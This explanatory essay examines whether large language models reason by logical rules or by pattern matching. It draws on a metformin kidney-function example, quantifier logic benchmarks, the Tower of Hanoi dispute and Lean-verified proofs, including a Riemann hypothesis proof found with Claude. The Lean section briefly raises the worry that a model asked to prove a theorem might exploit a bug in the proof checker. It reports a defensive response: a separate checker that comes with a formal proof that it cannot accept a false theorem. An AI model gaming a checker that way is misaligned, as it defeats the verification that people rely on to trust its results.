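# Do large language models reason logically or match patterns? Evidence from structured prediction and clinical decisions

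## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. People ask chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, questions that require inference: whether a proof holds, whether a drug is safe for a certain patient, which diagnosis fits a set of findings. Researchers disagree about how LLMs produce their answers. Some hold that an LLM applies general rules to the facts it is given, and others that it reproduces regularities learned from text, so that its answer depends on how closely the new case resembles old ones. In medicine the difference matters most for unusual patients, because both accounts predict the same answer for an ordinary one.

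### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", most of the probability might fall on "be". Software then picks a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The software can always pick the most probable token, but it usually chooses with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

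*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, on text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting network continues a text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Post-training adjusts the weights again, using example answers and people's rankings of the network's outputs. After that, an LLM can still learn a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

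Some infer from this mechanism that an LLM cannot reason. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that LLMs generate text from learned associations, and that they appear to make inferences because their training data contains human writing. Millière and Buckner consider it a fallacy to conclude directly from a model's being trained to predict tokens that it does nothing else. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not describe everything the trained network computes. A network could predict the last line of a sum by adding or by matching it to similar sums, and only experiments can show which it does.

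A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that asking a model to "think step by step" raised its accuracy on simple logic and arithmetic. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which are LLMs that write a long chain of thought by default. The extra text helps because one pass through the network allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. A model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can spread a long computation over many passes.

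It is much less certain that the text also describes the model's computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, where replacing correct reasoning chains with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal task. In another study it cites, 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on open reasoning models' answers to mathematics questions. A sensible-looking chain is therefore weak evidence that the answer followed from a rule. A safer test is to vary the question and check how the answer changes.

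Tool use means the model runs code, a calculator, a solver or a search while it works. In medicine, the tool may be a drug database or a program that computes a clinical score. Tools execute steps exactly, which changes what a test measures, because the model and its tools together may correctly apply a rule that the model alone would get wrong.

### One rule and two ways of answering

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, build a test case on a limit to its use: patients with severe kidney impairment should not take it, because it can bring on lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors gauge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and the cut-off is 30. Written as a rule:

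For every patient x, if eGFR(x) < 30, then metformin is unsafe for x.

The words "for every" extend the rule to patients whom no textbook describes. "There exists" comes in when someone checks a whole prescription:

A prescription is unsafe for x if there exists a drug d on it such that d is unsafe for x.

One such drug is enough, even if the others are suitable. Quantified inference means drawing this kind of conclusion about a particular case. The test patient is a 68-year-old woman with an eGFR of 25 who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. A rule follower finds her eGFR, compares it with the threshold of 30, substitutes her for x and concludes that metformin is unsafe for her. Her prescription therefore contains at least one unsafe drug. Neither her age nor the phrasing of the note affects this inference.

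Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's term "noncontent-specific" computation for procedures that run the same way whatever their inputs are about. Experiments can test whether a model uses rules in this sense. Some philosophers require more than rule use for reasoning. Paul Boghossian requires a reasoner to take the premises as justifying the conclusion. By that definition, a system without beliefs cannot reason, however well it scores on tests.

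A pattern matcher instead answers by resemblance to texts it has seen. Texts that mention type 2 diabetes and metformin together mostly describe a drug that lowers blood sugar and helps the patient. For a patient with an eGFR of 90, both the resemblance and the rule lead to the right answer. For the woman with an eGFR of 25, the resemblance still suggests benefit, although the rule indicates harm. A test made up of typical patients therefore cannot distinguish pattern matching from applying the rule, however many patients it includes.

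### What "pattern matching" can mean

The phrase covers at least three mechanisms, and they fail in different places.

An LLM may answer a question by recalling a solution it memorised from its training text. Millière and Buckner note that LLMs do store some passages word for word, but that they also produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, so recall cannot explain all their output. If a model is less accurate on new questions than on old ones of equal difficulty, memorisation contributed to its score on the old ones. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), describes a possible case from an American mathematics competition, in which people did better on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 paper but the models tested did worse.

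Following a surface cue is different because it works on new questions. The cue is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, such as a high percentage of recovered patients in a report on a drug. Someone who relies on that percentage will call the drug effective even when the study had no comparison group. A tester can detect this by changing the correct answer while keeping the cue, or removing the cue while keeping the correct answer, and then checking whether the responses still follow the cue.

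In the third mechanism, generalising by graded resemblance, the whole content of a case affects the answer, and accuracy is highest for cases that closely resemble familiar ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives an example in which Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and the answer would be the same if a painting replaced Chicago. Someone who applies the rule should find both versions equally easy, but someone who works by resemblance may find the painting harder, because people tend to picture a painting in a room, where they seldom think in compass directions. The sign of this mechanism is accuracy that changes gradually with content that should make no difference.

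The metformin rule shows how the answers would come apart. The last column is a guess about tendencies, since resemblance yields no sharp verdicts.

| Patient with type 2 diabetes on metformin | By the rule | By the cue "kidney disease" | By resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR 90 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| eGFR 25, note names severe kidney disease | unsafe | unsafe | probably unsafe |
| eGFR 25, one number in a long list of results | unsafe | allowed | probably allowed |
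| eGFR 55, note names kidney disease | allowed | unsafe | either |

A model that only memorised would be right wherever its training text contained the same case with its answer. Graded resemblance is the hardest of the three to distinguish from rule use, because with enough examples it can produce the same answers as a rule in nearly every case that arises. A model that follows rules but makes mistakes under a heavy load will also show errors that increase gradually. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two, which is one reason some researchers look inside the network.

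The metformin check is a small structured prediction task, which here means a task that asks for a label or decision based on several stated variables. (In machine learning, the phrase also refers to predicting outputs made of linked parts, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence.) Success requires evidence integration, meaning that every relevant item affects the final answer in the right direction. Some of these tasks follow an exact rule, but diagnosis often has none and requires inferring the most likely explanation of the findings. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, classes this as abductive reasoning. When the data are tables of measurements, researchers can also give them to a baseline, a simpler or older statistical method, and compare its results with the LLM's.

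### Three positions

Jullien and colleagues hold that LLMs often have the relevant medical knowledge but lack the "structured, composable internal representations" needed to use it reliably. Composable means that the parts of a case keep their roles when they combine. For example, a drug may suit a diagnosis and a dose may be usual for that drug, yet that dose may be dangerous for a patient with that diagnosis. Their evidence comes from a test on clinical trial statements in which models endorsed a medical fact and then failed to apply it. They contrast real reasoning with surface-level pattern completion, an idea for which they cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Such sceptics can still credit what the models achieve. Marcus and Ernest Davis, for example, wrote in 2025 that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is something successful mathematicians may list on their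 CVs for life.

In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati offers a related working hypothesis, that LLMs perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) gives a reason to take such views seriously. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, LLMs score high on material like their training data, but their scores decline quickly on unfamiliar material.

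Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is a prominent defender of the contrary claim, that LLMs have acquired real inference. When Quanta Magazine asked him about OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, he said the model "is reasoning like a human would". But his employer sells the model, and it published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought rather than the raw text. Still, no one had solved the problem before, so the model could not simply have recalled the solution, although it could still have skilfully combined known steps. Kambhampati replies that proofs and programs are either right or wrong, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Medicine seldom offers such a signal, so success in mathematics may not carry over.

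Philosophers and psychologists have defended LLM cognition on other grounds. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who call LLMs "just" next-token predictors rarely specify which capacity is missing or show that it is missing. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing, as Millière and Buckner report it, that everyone already says, literally and reliably, that an LLM answered a question, and that answering makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions. That argument relies on ordinary speech and does not help predict whether an LLM will give the right answer for the next unusual patient.

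Studdiford and Lupyan question the assumption, which the other camps tend to share, that people reason by abstract rules. Psychologists have long known that they often do not. People who can state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistake 798 for odd, and many who solve a logic puzzle about under-age drinkers fail the same puzzle when it uses letters and numbers. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that neural networks, biological or artificial, ordinarily solve problems by pattern matching, and they support this with an experiment on people and LLMs. They do not deny that either can also represent abstract structure. Bubeck also compares LLMs to people, but to argue that LLMs reason, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that much everyday human reasoning is pattern matching too.

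### History: 2021 to 2025

The debate predates current models. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave sceptics their best-known phrase in the title of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which described systems that string words together by probability without understanding. In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small logic puzzles, but that their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within the month that some answers were too long to write out and some puzzles had no solution. The Apple group conceded the second point, removed the impossible puzzles and stood by its other results. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran two of the puzzles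 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found each side partly right. Bubeck now calls the Apple results wrong and attributes them to a training quirk in obsolete models. Whether or not he is right, the dispute shows why test designers should check that each puzzle can be solved and that its answer is short enough to write out.

### Test designs

A perturbation test changes one feature of a problem and checks whether the answer changes only when it should. It needs some changes that should alter the answer, such as raising the eGFR from 25 to 55 when the question is whether to prescribe metformin, and some that should not, such as reordering the sentences of the note. If every change were harmless, a system that ignored the patient altogether would pass. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes outright failure from success that is unstable under small variations,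 and only paired items reveal this instability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for the general argument that sceptics build on such instability. The test can mislead in medicine, because a change that looks harmless, such as a different age or sex, can properly alter a diagnosis.

Controlled difficulty means keeping the rules of a task fixed while making the instance larger. The Apple group used the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same short procedure solves every size, so anyone who can carry it out needs only more time for a taller stack. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

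Lawsen objected that the test confused an inability to solve the puzzle with a failure to write out every move. Some models stopped early and wrote that the list would get too long. Several models wrote a correct program when asked for one that would print the solution for 15 disks, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Other researchers had attributed failures on long answers to accumulated errors. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p, it writes T tokens without an error with probability pᵀ, which is just under 37 per cent for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. Lawsen rejected the claim that this is a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt to them.

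The objection about length is weaker at eight disks than at fifteen. Lawsen estimates ten tokens a move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first illegal move came after about 40 moves, which is an error rather than a decision to stop. A constant error rate also fits the results poorly, because it would put the first error at about the same depth in every puzzle, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten. Giving the models the procedure in the prompt did not help either. The Apple group barred tools because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program might show only recall.

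The third design tests whether a model can apply a fact it knows. A tester asks for the fact directly, then sets a problem that depends on it. An LLM may confirm that metformin is dangerous at an eGFR below 30 and still accept a statement that the 68-year-old woman will benefit from her treatment. Ignorance of the fact cannot explain that error, but other explanations are possible. The model may have failed to pick out the relevant fact without a direct question pointing to it, or it may have interpreted the instructions differently than the tester intended.

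### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to LLMs. A model may answer correctly from memory or a lucky cue without having the ability, or it may answer wrongly because of an obstacle unrelated to that ability, such as a limit on output length, an ambiguous label or a puzzle without a solution.

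On its own, this distinction could excuse any failure. Researchers can test it by removing the suspected obstacle and trying again, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still faltered at around eight disks, so output length cannot be the full explanation. They also tested the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple group had at first included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. On solvable versions with a boat for four, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs, a task of up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

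Asking a model the same question several times helps identify random errors, which should appear in some runs but not others. An error that appears in every run needs another explanation, though the model may be consistently misreading the task rather than lacking an ability.

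## Logic problems with quantifiers and computer-checked proofs

A model that gets the metformin question wrong may have misread the note, been wrong about the drug or made a faulty inference. Logic problems make faulty inferences easier to isolate, because they state every rule the solver needs and a program can compute the right answer. They show how well models handle quantifiers unaided. Mathematical proofs provide a different kind of evidence. LLMs have recently proved new theorems in a language that lets a computer reject any invalid step.

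### Chains of "for every" rules

First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements with "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Its predicates can express a property of one thing, such as "x is enrolled", or a relation between several, such as "x is heavier than y". Monadic first-order logic allows only properties. It can express the rule that metformin is unsafe for every patient with an eGFR below 30, if having such an eGFR counts as a property. The rule about whole prescriptions needs a relation, since "d is unsafe for x" relates a drug to a patient.

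In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles in monadic logic. Each puzzle has premises and a proposed conclusion. The right answer is True if the premises guarantee the conclusion, False if they guarantee its opposite, and Unknown if they do neither. The program first builds a chain of rules in which the first property implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on. The depth is the number of rules in this chain. The program then picks rules at random and adds either a further condition with "and" or an alternative outcome with "or". The width is the number of these additions.

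Here is a small puzzle made by this method, with depth 2 and width 2. The first rule comes from the paper's example about university students, and the rest is an illustration.

- For every student, if the student has passed the comprehensive exam and is enrolled in the capstone course, then the student is eligible to graduate.
- For every student, if the student is eligible to graduate, then the student attends the ceremony or receives the diploma by post.

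The capstone course and the post are the two additions. Chained together, the rules imply a single longer one:

∀x: exam(x) ∧ capstone(x) → ceremony(x) ∨ post(x)

The generator moves part of this combined rule into the facts. For example, the facts might be that every student has passed the exam and that no student receives the diploma by post. The rest of the rule becomes the conclusion that every student enrolled in the capstone course attends the ceremony.

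To derive it, take any student enrolled in the capstone course and assume nothing else about her.

1. She has passed the exam, because every student has.
2. She meets both conditions of the first rule, so she is eligible to graduate.
3. By the second rule, she attends the ceremony or receives her diploma by post.
4. No student receives it by post, so she attends the ceremony.

Since she could have been any enrolled student, the conclusion holds for all of them and the answer is True. For a False puzzle, the generator keeps the facts and proposes the opposite, that some enrolled student does not attend. For an Unknown puzzle, it could drop the fact about the post, add that every student is enrolled, and propose that every student attends the ceremony. Some students might get their diplomas by post instead, so the premises don't determine whether the proposed statement is true.

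The generator can also add distractors, rules that share properties with the real ones but don't affect the answer. For example, a distractor might be that every student who has passed the exam and plays a sport is eligible to graduate. DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM used in its reasoning mode, then translated the formulas into English about food, animals, university life or mathematics. The same model translated the English back into formulas, and Vampire, an automated theorem prover, solved them. Zheng and colleagues kept a puzzle only if Vampire's answer matched the intended one. A mistranslated rule could pass this check if it left the answer unchanged, in which case the puzzle's label would still be correct but its difficulty would change.

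The finished benchmark has 2,880 puzzles. Each has a depth and width from 5 to 20, up to 20 distractors, and premises in random order. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of eight model configurations answered correctly, overall and by puzzle type. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | All | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
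| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

Gemini made about 28 mistakes in 2,880 puzzles, and neither it nor GPT-5.4 at high effort got noticeably worse at a depth and width of 20. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs only match surface features. The program generated new puzzles, so the models could not have memorised them, and the premises were shuffled, so their order gave no clues. Turning on chain of thought raised GPT-5.4's score from 60 to 97 per cent.

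The other models did get worse as the puzzles grew. Between the smallest and the largest puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 percentage points and DeepSeek's reasoning mode lost 13. Adding 20 distractors also lowered scores, from 97 to 88 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and from 77 to 50 per cent for the older Qwen3-32B. This gradual decline is consistent with both matching patterns by degree of resemblance and applying rules but making mistakes when there is more to process.

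The mistakes on False puzzles are more informative. GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered Unknown to 88 per cent of these puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 per cent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to a tendency to reason forward from the premises. To refute "there exists an animal that builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet", a solver has to show that no animal can have all three properties, most directly by supposing that one does and finding a contradiction. On that puzzle, GPT-5.4 at high effort failed to find the contradiction and concluded that the premises left the question open. A clinician needs the same kind of inference to establish that no drug on a list is unsafe.

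Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy varied by topic when the logical structure stayed the same, which is the classic sign of graded resemblance. But some of that variation may come from the puzzles. In one mathematics puzzle, the premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the solver must decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). DeepSeek's reasoning mode answered True, because Mersenne numbers are odd. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error, since the solver should use only the premises. The model's mistake was to bring in a fact of arithmetic, but its inference was valid given that fact. The puzzle also broke their own instructions, which required properties with independent meanings, because being even and being a Mersenne number are not independent.

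### One sentence at a time

A model can also make mistakes when reasoning from a single quantified sentence. Logicians call drawing a conclusion from one such sentence alone immediate inference. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Immediate Inference* (2026) with the four classical forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, and some S are not P.

The statement "all patients with an eGFR below 30 should avoid metformin" implies that all patients who need not avoid metformin have an eGFR of at least 30. This step, contraposition, negates both terms and swaps them. Conversion swaps the terms without negating them, which gives "all patients who should avoid metformin have an eGFR below 30". That does not follow, because there are other reasons to avoid the drug. The weaker claim that some patients who should avoid metformin have an eGFR below 30 does follow, but only if at least one patient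 with such an eGFR exists, a condition that matters for the results. A third step, obversion, turns "all S are P" into "no S are non-P".

The benchmark has 5,284 items. Jiang and colleagues drew true sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made false ones by pairing classes at random. They also replaced words with symbols or meaningless strings to remove the content. In one task, the model judged whether a transformed sentence was correct. In another, it received a true sentence and judged whether a second sentence with the same terms was true, false or undetermined. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025 and are older than those in the QMFOL test.

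The main test used factual sentences and gave no definitions or examples. On the transformations, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 98.4 per cent and OpenAI's o3 averaged 97.9, while GPT-4.1 scored 60.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.4, and the four open models between 16 and 44. On the second task, Gemini scored 99.8 per cent and o3 scored 77.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models switch between following structure and matching surface patterns, and that they lack a stable grasp of quantifiers and negation.

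In the second task, o3 scored between 98.8 and 100 per cent on eight of the twelve sentence pairs and between 22.8 and 38.0 per cent on the other four. Those four are the only pairs that depend on S having members. "All S are P" implies "some S are P" in traditional logic but not in modern logic, where "all unicorns are white" counts as true when there are no unicorns. Jiang and colleagues scored by the traditional rules, so a model that used modern rules would lose marks on just these four pairs while reasoning correctly.

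That explanation does not fully justify o3's answers. Converting "all S are P" into "some P are S" also requires S to have members, and o3 gave the traditional answer there 96.8 per cent of the time. It seems to have followed one convention in the first task and the other in the second. A person could do the same if the wording of the first task suggested a traditional logic textbook, but o3 still treated the same premise as supporting a conclusion in one setting and not in another.

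Gemini's one sharp drop, to 10 per cent on the contraposition of "no S are P", may have a similar cause. Jiang and colleagues treat that transformation as invalid, but traditional textbooks allow a weakened form, "some non-P are not non-S", on the same assumption that S has members. A model that applied this weakened form would call the transformation valid and get the item wrong.

Other answers are wrong under either convention. "Some S are not P" doesn't settle whether no S are P, yet GPT-4.1 got this right only 14 per cent of the time. The smallest Llama model scored zero on every pair where the first statement leaves the second undetermined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on the obversion of "all S are P", which simply restates it as "no S are non-P". A score of exactly zero suggests that the model misinterpreted the task rather than made random errors.

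Jiang and colleagues tested that possibility by adding definitions to the prompt. For the open models of about 70 billion parameters, a definition raised accuracy on contraposition by 48 percentage points and worked examples added another 26, so much of their failure came from lacking a definition of "contraposition". The large commercial models instead lost about 5 points. Jiang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between immediate inference and other reasoning benchmarks, and estimate that immediate inference mediates about 40 per cent of the effect on syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises. The correlation is weak evidence that one skill underlies the other, since stronger models tend to do better on both.

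### What Lean verifies

Most mathematics needs relations as well as properties, and it often places one quantifier inside another. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps to do by hand. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language and proof checker for this purpose. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) illustrates it with a proof that there are infinitely many primes. One can state that theorem as follows:

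∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ p is prime

For every natural number n, there exists a prime p > n. The order of the quantifiers matters, because "there exists a p such that for every n, p > n" would mean that one number is larger than all numbers, which is false. Monadic logic cannot express the theorem, because "p > n" relates two numbers.

A list of primes does not prove it, however long the list. The proof has to work for an n about which it assumes nothing:

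1. Let n be any natural number, and multiply all the numbers from 1 to n together to get n!. Add 1.
2. Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1. Then p is prime, because any smaller factor of p would also divide n! + 1.
3. If p were at most n, it would divide n!. It would then divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1. That is impossible, so p is greater than n.

For example, if n = 5, then 5! + 1 is 121, and its smallest factor above 1 is 11. In Lean, the author writes out each of these steps, and the software accepts the theorem only if every step follows.

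Lean does not check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a reader who saw only that the statement compiled could easily be misled. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

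The checker could also have a bug. Lean relies on a small central program, the kernel, to approve every proof, but users can also export a proof and run it through other, independently written checkers (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in these programs, and some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

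### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The points where ζ equals zero govern how the primes are distributed. Some of these zeros are easy to find: they lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is about all the others:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and there exists no natural number n with s = −2(n + 1), then the real part of s is 1/2.

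Like the theorem about primes, it covers infinitely many cases, and no amount of calculation with individual zeros can establish it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

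*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version of the statement for Mathlib, and experts vetted it before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument. Other large AI-written proofs lack this safeguard. Buzzard's post mentions a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

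Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the main theorems depend. Those theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

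Mathematicians' understanding of the argument lags far behind its verification. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. It relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's short summary of the argument read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

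### Recall and new theorems

As with the unit distance problem, Claude could not have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of it, but mathematicians had published a proof long before. A surface cue cannot explain the Riemann result either. A cue might help a model guess that the hypothesis is true, as most mathematicians already believed, but it would not supply millions of lines that fit together.

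The model may still have generalised by resemblance to earlier arguments. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a number theorist told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Lean checks only the finished argument, so it cannot show whether the model found a step by applying a rule, by analogy or by trial and error.

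But this possibility supports the sceptics less than it may seem to, because Lean only rejects invalid steps and doesn't suggest useful ones. Nearly every point in a proof allows countless valid steps that don't help to prove the theorem. Whatever chose the useful steps had to be sensitive to the structure of the problem. If that is pattern matching, then pattern matching can do much of what people usually call mathematical reasoning.

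### Guidance, retries and feedback

Some of that sensitivity came from Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he says that he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument links a series of constructions in a chain, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. His account is the main evidence for who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

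Gary Marcus puts more weight on the human contribution. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he calls the result amazing but argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have reached it alone. It took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Marcus may be right about this proof, and Quanta Magazine also judged that it seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Expert guidance is less convincing as a general explanation of AI-found proofs. According to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting, OpenAI obtained most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote of the company's earlier solution to the unit distance problem that the model used difficult mathematics produced by people, but that no person deserved credit for the solution itself.

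Repeated attempts also played some part. In August, according to Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. The finished code contains no record of failed approaches, so we can't tell from it how often Claude was right on the first try.

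With a checker, a model can reliably complete long arguments that it would almost never get right by itself. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 4 times in 100,000. If a checker rejects each bad step as it appears and the model tries again, the same model will finish a correct argument after about ten extra attempts in total. In practice, errors are not independent, and some steps may be beyond a model however often it tries.

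Marcus's second objection is therefore the more important one for medicine. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over years. Few other fields have anything comparable. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates the breadth of LLMs, since the same kind of model that writes proofs also answers medical questions. But Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that LLMs' ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

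There is some evidence that errors get through without a checker. OpenAI released 722 papers in October and had retracted three by mid-November because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Three is a small share of the release, but it includes only errors noticed within about five weeks. People make errors too. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

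The QMFOL puzzles are the better guide to unaided inference because the models answered them without a checker. The best model got 99% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80% right, on problems much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis. Sonnet 4.6 may be a much weaker model than the one Alpöge used, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of Lean alone. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge one model's unaided answers by what a related model achieved with a checker.

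Lean could also verify a simple medical inference. Given the rule about metformin and the premise that a patient's eGFR is 25, it would confirm that the drug is unsafe for her. It could not check whether 25 was her current result or whether the rule covered her case. Someone would still have to translate her notes correctly into formal premises, and a formal statement can look right and be wrong, as the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

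## What happens inside the models

When a model's answers alone don't show whether it used a rule or graded resemblance, researchers with access to its weights can record the computation behind an answer, change one part of it and run the rest again. Most models they have examined this way are small or medium-sized and answered without a chain of thought, so the findings apply less directly to the reasoning models that did best on the logic puzzles.

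### Reading and altering a network

Nearly all LLMs are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components process each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text are called activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the prompt.

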